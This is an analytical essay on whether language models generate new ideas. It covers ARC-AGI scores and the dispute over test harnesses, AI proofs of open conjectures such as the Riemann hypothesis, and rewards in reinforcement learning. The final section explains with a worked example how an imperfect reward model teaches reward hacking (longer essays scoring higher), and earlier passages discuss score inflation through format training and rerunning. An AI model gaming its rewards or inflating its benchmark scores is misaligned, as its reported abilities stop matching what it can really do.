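| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, read in any direction | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | A few functions applied to one another | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

Three solved examples in the prompt added only 0.8 percentage points on average. Letting a model run its program and correct it up to five times helped more, raising GPT-5.4's score on Befunge-98 from 2.5% to 11.2%. That was the best score, equal to 9 of the 80 problems.

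Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to a lack of training data. But the design of each language seems to matter at least as much, since in their own figures the models did best on Befunge-98, which has fewer public repositories than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck. The languages are difficult by design, and an experienced Python programmer would also struggle to write a sorting algorithm in Brainfuck. A fairer comparison would use an invented language that is as convenient as Python but looks different. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy on Pyth, a compressed relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

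*EsoLang-Bench* also gave the models eight attempts at each problem and interpreted the lack of improvement as a limit on their capability. Eight attempts are too few to show this, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all of them about 92% of the time. Practice can also make a large difference. A small model that at first never solved Manufactoria's puzzles, which are written in a language it had never read, learned to solve all the puzzles of one kind after enough practice. The *EsoLang-Bench* scores therefore measure what models could do from documentation and a few examples in early 2026, and later models may do much better.

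### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. He argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task by supplying enough practice or built-in knowledge. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed ten million games to learn and the other a hundred, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

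This definition is separate from the distinction between deepening and extending abilities. The small model that mastered Manufactoria's sequence puzzles extended its abilities, but it needed hundreds of thousands of attempts, which a person would not. The number of attempts matters to Chollet because real situations that demand intelligence often don't offer thousands of chances to practice, though it may not matter to someone who cares about what trained models can eventually do.

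He designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that require very little prior knowledge. A solver has to recognize objects, count and understand simple geometry, but doesn't need language or facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it. The puzzle below is a made-up example, much smaller than the real ones. The digits stand for colors, and 0 is an empty square.

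| Row | Example 1: before → after | Example 2: before → after | Test: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 0 0 → 0 0 0 | 4 0 1 → 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 → ? |
| Middle | 0 3 0 → 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 → 4 0 0 | 2 5 0 → ? |
| Bottom | 0 0 0 → 2 3 0 | 1 0 0 → 1 0 1 | 0 0 3 → ? |

In the first example, both colored squares drop to the bottom row. The second example shows what happens when two squares share a column: the 4 comes to rest on top of the 1. The squares behave like blocks falling under gravity, so the answer is an empty top row, then 0 5 0, then 2 5 3. A person sees this almost immediately, but a program has to find a rule that fits both examples and is also the one the designer intended.

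Language models' scores on these puzzles rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this jump "surprising and important". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which had the same format as the scored puzzles but were not the same puzzles.

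ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a second version in early 2025. It has the same format, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes its puzzles as more complex and harder to generalize to. Language models caught up again. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, with the best models from Anthropic and Google within a few points of it.

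Small systems have also improved. In the foundation's yearly contest, entries must run offline on hidden puzzles, which keeps the questions from leaking to an AI company. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen built the winning system.

Very small networks can do well on these puzzles, which makes a good score harder to interpret. Mithil Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using 67 cents of computing, and it solved 44% of a public set of version 1 puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the practice puzzles. The network has never read any text, so solving this much of the test evidently does not require a broad ability to reason. But it trains on each new puzzle's worked examples before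 answering, so it does learn rules that are new to it, although it solved only 7% of version 2.

### Games without instructions

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees all the evidence at once, but in the third, released in March 2026, the solver has to gather it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 handmade games, each of which at least two people had solved without special training. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and a list of allowed actions with names such as ACTION3. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Later levels of a game add new mechanics to the earlier ones.

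In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to recreate a small target picture shown in the top left corner. ACTION3 rotates a bucket and ACTION5 dips it in paint. The direction the bucket faces determines which side gets the paint, so the solution is to turn the bucket to match the target and then dip it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found the rotation by its fourth step and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two and scored 0% on the game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 interpreted the game as being about falling sand or flooding an area with color.

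Analysts at ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and repeatedly found this kind of mistake. Both models treated unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger, Pong and other games from their training data, then wasted moves testing the comparison. Ruthenis had predicted something similar a year earlier in his account of templates. Clearing a level could also mislead a model. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. It kept acting on that assumption in the second level, which required pushing shapes into place, and never recovered.

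ARC Prize scores a model by its *action efficiency*, which compares the number of actions it took on each level with a baseline from first-time human players. A score of 100% means the model finished every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. A model that tries every action until something works scores low even if it wins. The baseline is hard to match. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score about 48%.

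Scores on the hidden games rose within months:

| Release in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

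The two columns use different software around the model (the "harness"), so they are different tests. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report of the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. ARC Prize does not name the harness used for Fable's 97.7% in its list of results, but it is evidently not the standard one.

Opus 5's result in July was the first sign that models were changing how they played. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize credited its lead to stronger logical reasoning. GPT-6 Astra went further. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan ahead. It used fewer actions than the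 median human tester on 96% of levels.

The models from the spring had failed to do this. They noticed single effects but did not combine them into rules. By the definitions used here, Astra's results count as extending compared with those models, which scored close to zero on the same kind of game. The results do not show which stage of training was responsible, because the models differ in many ways, including size and pre-training text.

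### The dispute over the harness

A model plays these games through a harness, which passes it each new grid, sends its chosen action to the game and controls what the model can see of earlier turns. ARC Prize kept its standard harness simple so that every company's model would play under the same conditions.

OpenAI objected in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company's researchers found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the researchers let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarize old material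 instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings available to every customer, if the company reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both its standard harness and the provider's adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and summarizes long histories.

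GPT-6 Astra's score depends heavily on the harness. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, scores rose eightfold in two months, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with the adapter.

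The adapter seems the better test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because it removes a handicap without adding knowledge of the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move would play these games badly, but that would not show that the person could not infer rules. The standard harness also measures how well a model selects what to write down when the rest will be lost. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, although GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher score with an adapter.

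Custom harnesses, by contrast, can supply part of the method. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that has the model write the game's mechanism as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and revise it before planning the next moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99%. The researchers reran the games that went badly and kept the better score, which inflates the result somewhat. They also reported these scores themselves, on games that anyone can study in advance. NVIDIA (2026) similarly raised Claude Opus 5's score on the 25 public games from 30% to 100% by running it inside an agent system with lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls.

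These results show the difference between carrying out a method and finding it. GPT-5.6 Sol could write a program for an unfamiliar game's rules and test it when the harness required this, but with the standard harness it mostly did not. Sotala had seen the same thing on a smaller scale, when Claude solved his sliding puzzle only after being asked a general question about how to approach such puzzles. GPT-6 Astra adopted a similar method two months later without being required to. Perhaps its training only made a habit of something earlier models could do on request. That habit accounts for most of the score on a test where the whole difficulty is knowing how to proceed.

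### Training on the format

Hidden games rule out memorized solutions but not practice on similar games, and the older versions show signs of such practice. People see an ARC puzzle as colored squares, but a model receives it as digits, and the prompt does not say which digit stands for which color. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) notes that some models still used the right color names in their reasoning. They must have learned the code in training, which is not surprising, since the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and many people have written about them. This shows that the models were familiar with the format, but it is not evidence that they had memorized the answers.

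The foundation also worries that its questions could leak. Its "semi-private" puzzles, which it uses to score commercial models, pass through the companies' servers during a test. ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic's terms for the model required the company to retain customers' data, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

If a developer prepared a model for the version 3 games, it more likely did so indirectly. It could generate thousands of small games with unexplained rules and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for winning them quickly. Astra's score of 96.7% with no extra reasoning is consistent with this, since it suggests a well-practiced routine for exploring such games. But strong general training could produce the same score, and the summary of earlier moves may also have made some reasoning unnecessary.

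If a developer did train a model this way, its score would overstate its intelligence on Chollet's definition, because action efficiency counts only the moves made during the test and ignores the practice beforehand. The training would still have changed what the model can do. Each hidden game has its own rules, so a routine that works on all of them has to include some way of discovering rules, and memorizing many games would not be enough. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that training adds tasks one at a time, unless "a task" can be as broad as figuring out an unfamiliar game.

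Games from outside the ARC format would provide a better check. OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model had surely read about the original. A stronger test would take models that do equally well on ARC-AGI-3 and compare them on several new games with different kinds of display and control, written by people with no connection to ARC Prize. If the models' scores varied widely, some had probably learned the ARC format more than the general skill.

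Even a perfect score would show only a limited kind of discovery. Each game has a definite set of rules that its designer chose, a person can find them in one sitting, and every action gets an immediate and accurate response. A solver needs only ordinary ideas, such as rotation, reflection and pushing. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal reports is supposed to require creating new ideas rather than applying known ones. So by the foundation's own account, version 3 does not test the ability to create new ideas.

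## What proofs of open problems show about new ideas

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, whereas the designer of each ARC-AGI game knew its rules before any model played it. A model that solves an open problem therefore can't be repeating a solution it has read, but it may have read every idea that the solution needs. Mathematicians have to work out how the proof succeeds and where its main steps came from to tell whether the model had a new idea, and they have barely started doing this for the biggest results of 2026.

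### Wyeth's challenge

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, whom Ruthenis credits with the picture of ability as scattered points, wrote that language models "have never done anything important." He said they had memorized more than any person could, but had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, quoted the passage and asked for counterexamples.

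Demski gave a second-hand example. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a language model for help and got an explanation of what was probably going wrong, along with a change that worked. The chemist assumed the idea came from the internet but could not find it there, even by searching for the exact details. Demski thought such stories plausible because models can infer facts that no training text states. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris, though people already knew where Paris was.

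Most of the readers' examples looked weaker on inspection. Google's AI co-scientist proposed five explanations for a puzzle about drug-resistant bacteria, and one matched a finding that biologists had not yet published. A reader then discovered that the biologists had given the system a related finding they had already published. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It did this by having a language model write millions of programs and keeping the best, so a skeptical reader considered it a marginal case.

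In a paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, language models suggested a conjecture and found a more elegant proof of it than the mathematicians' own. The mathematicians picked that proof out from many wrong ones. One reader argued that this is normal, because mathematicians also think up several half-baked generalizations, reject most of them and follow up on an accident among the rest. In this reader's view, a model that thinks up ideas and a person who rejects the bad ones share the credit. Wyeth replied that people had proved the result first, and that it might not have been new anyway.

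Wyeth also said that a proof of any open conjecture would satisfy him, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for that purpose.

### Theorems that specialists wanted

The first convincing examples were single steps. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), Aaronson describes a problem in quantum computing in which he needed to know how close the largest eigenvalue of a matrix came to 1 as a parameter θ changed. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space.) After half an hour of failed suggestions and corrections, GPT-5 told him to look at the sum

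1/(1 − λ₁(θ)) + 1/(1 − λ₂(θ)) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N(θ))

where the λ's are the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.9 contributes 10 to this sum and one of 0.999 contributes 1,000, so the total shows when any of them gets near 1. The sum is also a ratio of polynomials whose degree Aaronson could control, which made it easy to analyze. He would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it. He also admitted that GPT-5 might have seen something similar in its training data, and nobody could rule that out.

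In May 2026 an OpenAI model met Wyeth's standard by disproving a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Erdős thought that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n. In commentary that OpenAI had requested, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the disproof the one interesting result that AI had produced on its own so far, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

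Litt's "so far" held for about ten weeks, until OpenAI announced at the start of August that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten more problems. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, had spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of them, the question of how fast the chance of winning a two-player quantum game falls when the players must win many copies at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that he had found earlier AI results on Erdős's problems "cool" but cared deeply about the new ones, so it was no longer true that language models had proved nothing anyone cared about.

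A list of successes doesn't show how often a model finds the idea a problem needs. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledging that the company's researchers had also tried other major problems without success. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on October 6 gives a rough success rate. According to Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI*, the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372, or about 9%. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

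The share of full solutions must be lower than 9%, since the 372 include partial progress. But specialists had left these problems unsolved, and further attempts would presumably have solved some more. The rate fits the recombination argument reasonably well. A model that has learned most published methods should be able to solve the open problems that need only an untried combination of those methods, and it should fail on many others. But the rate would also fit a model that occasionally produces a new idea, so telling the two apart requires examining the proofs.

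### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed more than twenty years earlier. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Suppose x, y and z can each be any whole number from 0 to 6, counting starts again at 0 after 6, and the constraints are y = x + 3, z = y + 2 and x = z + 2. All three can hold at once because 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and adding 7 returns x to its original value. When all the constraints in a game can hold at once, a program finds a solution quickly by trying each value for one variable and using the constraints to calculate the others.

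The conjecture covers the case where a few constraints have to fail. It is that for any small ε, there is some number of values each variable can take for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints (a share of 1 − ε) can hold together from games in which at most a share ε can. If the conjecture is true, then unless P = NP, no efficient program can approximate many practical problems even slightly better than known methods do.

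Proofs of this kind often depend on a code that represents one value as a large table, so that a test can detect a fake table by reading very few entries. The standard example is the long code, which has one table entry for each subset of the k possible values. The entry is 1 if the subset contains the true value and 0 if not. For k = 20, the table has about a million entries. A noise test picks a random subset, switches each of the k values in or out of it with a probability of, say, 1%, and compares the entries for the old and new subsets. In a genuine table, the two entries differ only if the true value was switched, so they disagree 1% of the time. In a fake table that records whether the subset contains more than half of all the values, they disagree about 6% of the time when k is large.

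Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked toward the conjecture for many years, read the new proof on the evening of its release. Her husband published her messages about it in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test," built up recursively, and that it was neither the long code nor the short code, a known alternative. She also found the paper almost unreadable. It relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, even though known impossibility results seemed to rule this out. She had to ask Astra what the central construction was supposed to achieve, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

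A leading specialist's judgement that a construction is completely new is better evidence than anyone had in 2025, but it is still a first reaction. Aaronson reported that almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by a human. People supplied the conjecture and a large theory of codes and noise tests around it. The model usually worked from one prompt per problem, so a person is unlikely to have suggested the code. Moshkovitz suspects that there may be a proof that uses a different code, which she considers natural. If she is right, a person might eventually have proved the conjecture without such a strange construction. Human researchers were making progress too. Three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumors of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

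Some other results contradicted what specialists believed, which is hard to explain if models only repeat the literature. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer with access to a suitable table of answers could carry out any quantum operation efficiently. Most researchers expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's model proved that it is yes. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to construct an object that, according to an influential 1996 paper, could not exist. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. A model can reach a surprising answer by familiar methods, so these results are clearer evidence that models can depart from expert opinion than that they can produce new ideas.

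### An old method and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is, in effect, the claim that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as chance would spread them. If each number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others, there would be about 78,600 primes below one million, give or take a few hundred. The real count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the difference between the estimate and the real count never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

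In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao explained that the problem was so prized because mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In October Tao still thought that something beyond current AI was needed, and he guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge and Claude finished their proof on November 16.

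In his announcement, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov about an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to limit how many solutions an equation can have. His method builds a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, several times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each of N solutions counts m times, then

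N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d / m

A polynomial of degree 1,000 that has one zero at each solution allows up to 1,000 solutions. If each zero counts 50 times, it allows only 20. The method gets its strength from this repetition, which mathematicians call multiplicity. They detect it by differentiating the polynomial, but they can't differentiate a whole number, so multiplicity is hard to find in the original problem.

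An argument that OpenAI had published struck Alpöge as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the start of the work to an OpenAI announcement on October 6. Alpöge wanted to combine two very different ideas he had seen at work in a simplified "toy" setting, and he steered the work toward a similar setting for the real problem. There, multiplicity was replaced by a theta lift, an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift acts somewhat like one more repeat of a zero. Claude suggested how many lifts to chain together, which was √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand for a sum up to one million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

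By this account, Alpöge saw which old argument to imitate and roughly where to look for the missing part, while Claude made at least one decisive choice and did most of the technical work. Alpöge acknowledges that he has little mastery of the advanced theory used in the later steps, and that where Claude was the expert he partly paraphrased a machine-written summary. As an Anthropic employee, he also has an interest in Claude's reputation, although he gives away credit he could have kept.

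In August, Claude had made progress on a related question about primes with much less guidance. Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic who is not a mathematician, told it to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but Howlett reports in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that James Maynard, a leading expert on primes, thought the result seemed to contain a real new idea.

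The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the November proof needed no new type of mathematics. That leaves Tao's other possibility, a new connection. Using chains of theta lifts to fill the role of multiplicity appears to be one, and Zador's comparison of five computer-checked proofs also suggests one. He sorted the steps of each proof into 35 fields of mathematics. The steps of the Riemann proof fell into 12 fields, and 29% of the links between them joined two different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs, which also included Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

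Zador's measurements are rough, as he says. A program assigned whole files to fields based on their names and the results in them. A proof that has to build up more background theory for the computer will also involve more fields, whatever its central idea.

Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. The comparison is right that a model can search broadly for useful facts. It fits Alpöge's account less well, because he and Claude knew from the analogy with Stepanov what kind of object they needed before they found it. Blind search through combinations would also have had no realistic chance of producing an argument this long.

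### Checked but not yet understood

Several mathematicians and philosophers deny that the result is a proof. Peter Sarnak of Princeton University said that the hypothesis had been "verified" but that he would call it a theorem only when people could explain it in a lecture (Xinhua, 2026, *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era*). He also stressed that the machine had used tools that mathematicians developed. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, similarly define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted computer-checked proof for years, remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

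These objections concern what people have gained from the proof, so they don't show that it lacks new ideas. It could contain a brilliant step that nobody has noticed yet. Sarnak's second point would also apply to Wiles, since every mathematician uses tools that others developed. But the lack of understanding makes novelty hard to judge. Williams concludes that the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will help elsewhere in mathematics.

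Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, dated two days after the announcement, is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it fully proves. It relies on the computer-checked version for the hardest parts of the argument.

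The proof has also become much shorter. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves the same theorems. The new version is less than half a percent as long as the original, so most of the original's length did not come from the number or difficulty of its ideas. Alpöge expects large simplifications, perhaps soon. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

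Comparison with a human proof would help. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has drafted a proof of about 940 pages that takes a different route, but he considers it far from ready. If he can repair it, specialists can check whether the two proofs share a central idea.

### Records that needed no new idea

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows what AI can achieve with an existing method. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are fractions. A line through two solutions meets the curve at a third solution, so a few starting solutions can generate infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent starting solutions that a curve needs. Most curves have rank 0 or 1.

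Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's November article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. All of the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Broadly, it starts with a family of curves that share many independent solutions and searches it for exceptional members that have more.

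Three new records in three months is fast progress for this subject. It is also a clear example of exploration in Boden's sense, because the searches worked within an existing framework. Mathematicians most want to know whether ranks have an upper limit. A list of record curves cannot show that they have none, because that would take an argument covering infinitely many curves, and the searches have not produced one.

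### Whether discoveries come faster

If models had become good at finding new ideas in general, discovery should have sped up in many fields. By August 2026, public records showed a sharp rise in one area, a likely rise in mathematics, and little change in others.

| What people counted | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 in all of 2025 | 36 by late June |
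| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in all of 2025 | 39 by early August |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in all of 2025 | 342 by early August |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points gained a year | No clear change |
| Exponent for matrix multiplication | 2.371339 in 2024 | No change by August |

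Models need few new ideas to find security flaws, because most flaws are familiar kinds of mistake in unfamiliar places. The records link 15 of cURL's 36 flaws to AI, 14 of them only because the credit names an AI security company as the finder's employer. Twelve of the 15 were of low severity. In mathematics, the number of papers measures activity, not quality. A better sign was that AI had helped to settle one of the 18 problems on Stephen Smale's list for the 21st century and two of the 100 on Ben Green's list, one only partly. Problems on such lists had been solved so slowly that three results in a year proved little.

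Progress on optimization tasks did not speed up in general, which is puzzling because each task has a single number to improve, and that suits trial and error. People may have spent much less computing power on these tasks than on security, and AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret.

The autumn's results make the August figures for mathematics look out of date. The last row of the table is the most striking case. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the exponent. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of 0.0024. OpenAI's October release included a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, a drop of about 0.12, which is fifty times that total. Aaronson notes that it uses a completely different approach from the earlier records. The Riemann hypothesis was on both Smale's list and David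 Hilbert's list of 1900. By December it was hard to miss the acceleration that had been doubtful in August, at least for problems with a precise statement.

### Proving theorems and making concepts

The mathematician David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues that proofs were never the hard part. His evidence is his own second-best theorem, which he could state easily and prove in a few pages once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like this theorem should exist, and then finding a framework in which anyone could express it. His definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other mathematicians. Bessis therefore thinks AI could take over producing theorems, for which mathematicians get most of their credit, without doing much of the work that matters.

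In August 2026 people at the leading companies agreed that models were not doing this work. Brown wrote after OpenAI's announcement that Astra was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). Schneier similarly complained that month that AI was weak at sustained theory. Others have started to ask how mathematicians should reward the remaining work. In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations," and Tao wants more credit for finding the right proof of a theorem, as opposed to the first one.

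Bessis's own career complicates his argument. He calls one of his definitions the "magic ingredient" in his solution of a classical problem, which he published in a leading journal. If hard theorems sometimes require new concepts, a machine that proves enough hard theorems will have to come up with concepts too. The code in the Unique Games proof seems to be a new concept. Nobody had defined it before, and introducing it required the intuition, whether from a person or a model, that a code of that kind would work where the known codes failed. The chain of theta lifts is a more mixed example, because Alpöge was already looking for a counterpart to multiplicity when Claude proposed how long the chain should be.

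A defender of Bessis could answer that each of these devices serves to prove only one theorem. His definitions matter because people used them for other purposes, and a theory has to organize many results that looked unrelated. A long proof can also succeed without a good concept that would have made it short. The first version of the Riemann proof looked like that, and the shorter version may too.

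There are small signs that mathematicians will build on AI constructions. One specialist, Engel, expects them to generalize the object that the 1996 paper had ruled out, producing what he calls a "little bit of a zoo." If they do, people will have developed a small subject from an AI's construction.

Historians of the subject can settle this disagreement in a few years by counting how many later papers use the new code, or any other definition that first appeared in an AI-made proof, to prove something different. It is too early to count now, because the Unique Games proof is two months old and Bessis's definitions took years to reach a textbook. Frequent use of these definitions would mean that models had produced concepts in the sense Bessis cares about. If mathematicians replace each strange construction with a natural one and forget the original, his distinction will have held up, even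 for proofs as hard as these.

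## Whether skill on checkable problems carries over to other work

Many of the clearest gains so far, including the Lean proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 scores, come from tasks that a program can check exactly. According to an intermediate view, this is because language models learn new reasoning where a program can check their answers, and much less where nobody can supply such a check, as in legal strategy, history or choosing a research question.

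Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks," though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their claim is about how well models perform, while the intermediate view also proposes a cause, which is that developers have exact rewards for some kinds of work and not for others.

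The argument depends on two further claims. The first is that reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over poorly to other work. If it carried over well, a model could learn to reason in mathematics and apply that reasoning to law. The second is that substitutes for an exact check, such as a second model's opinion, are too unreliable to train on. If they were reliable, developers could use them to reward good legal work directly.

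### What an unreliable reward teaches

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so it improves a model's work only to the extent that the score reflects quality. An imperfect score can still be useful at first but become misleading as training continues.

Suppose a second model scores groups of 16 essays and gives slightly higher scores to longer ones. Early in training, differences in quality give the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, and differences in length add variation with a standard deviation of 3. If quality and length are unrelated, quality accounts for 10² / (10² + 3²), or about 92%, of the variance in scores. Later, all the essays are fairly good, and the standard deviation from quality falls to 1 point. If the standard deviation from length is still 3, quality now accounts for only 10% of the variance. DeepSeek's formula divides by the group's standard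 deviation, so these small differences affect training as much as the earlier large ones did, and the model being trained now learns mainly to write longer essays.

Even exact checks can mislead, because a program may check only part of what matters. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) warns that higher scores on two checkable problems, one of them about scheduling activities, may reflect superficial strategies rather than real learning of the task.

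### From mathematics to planning and medicine

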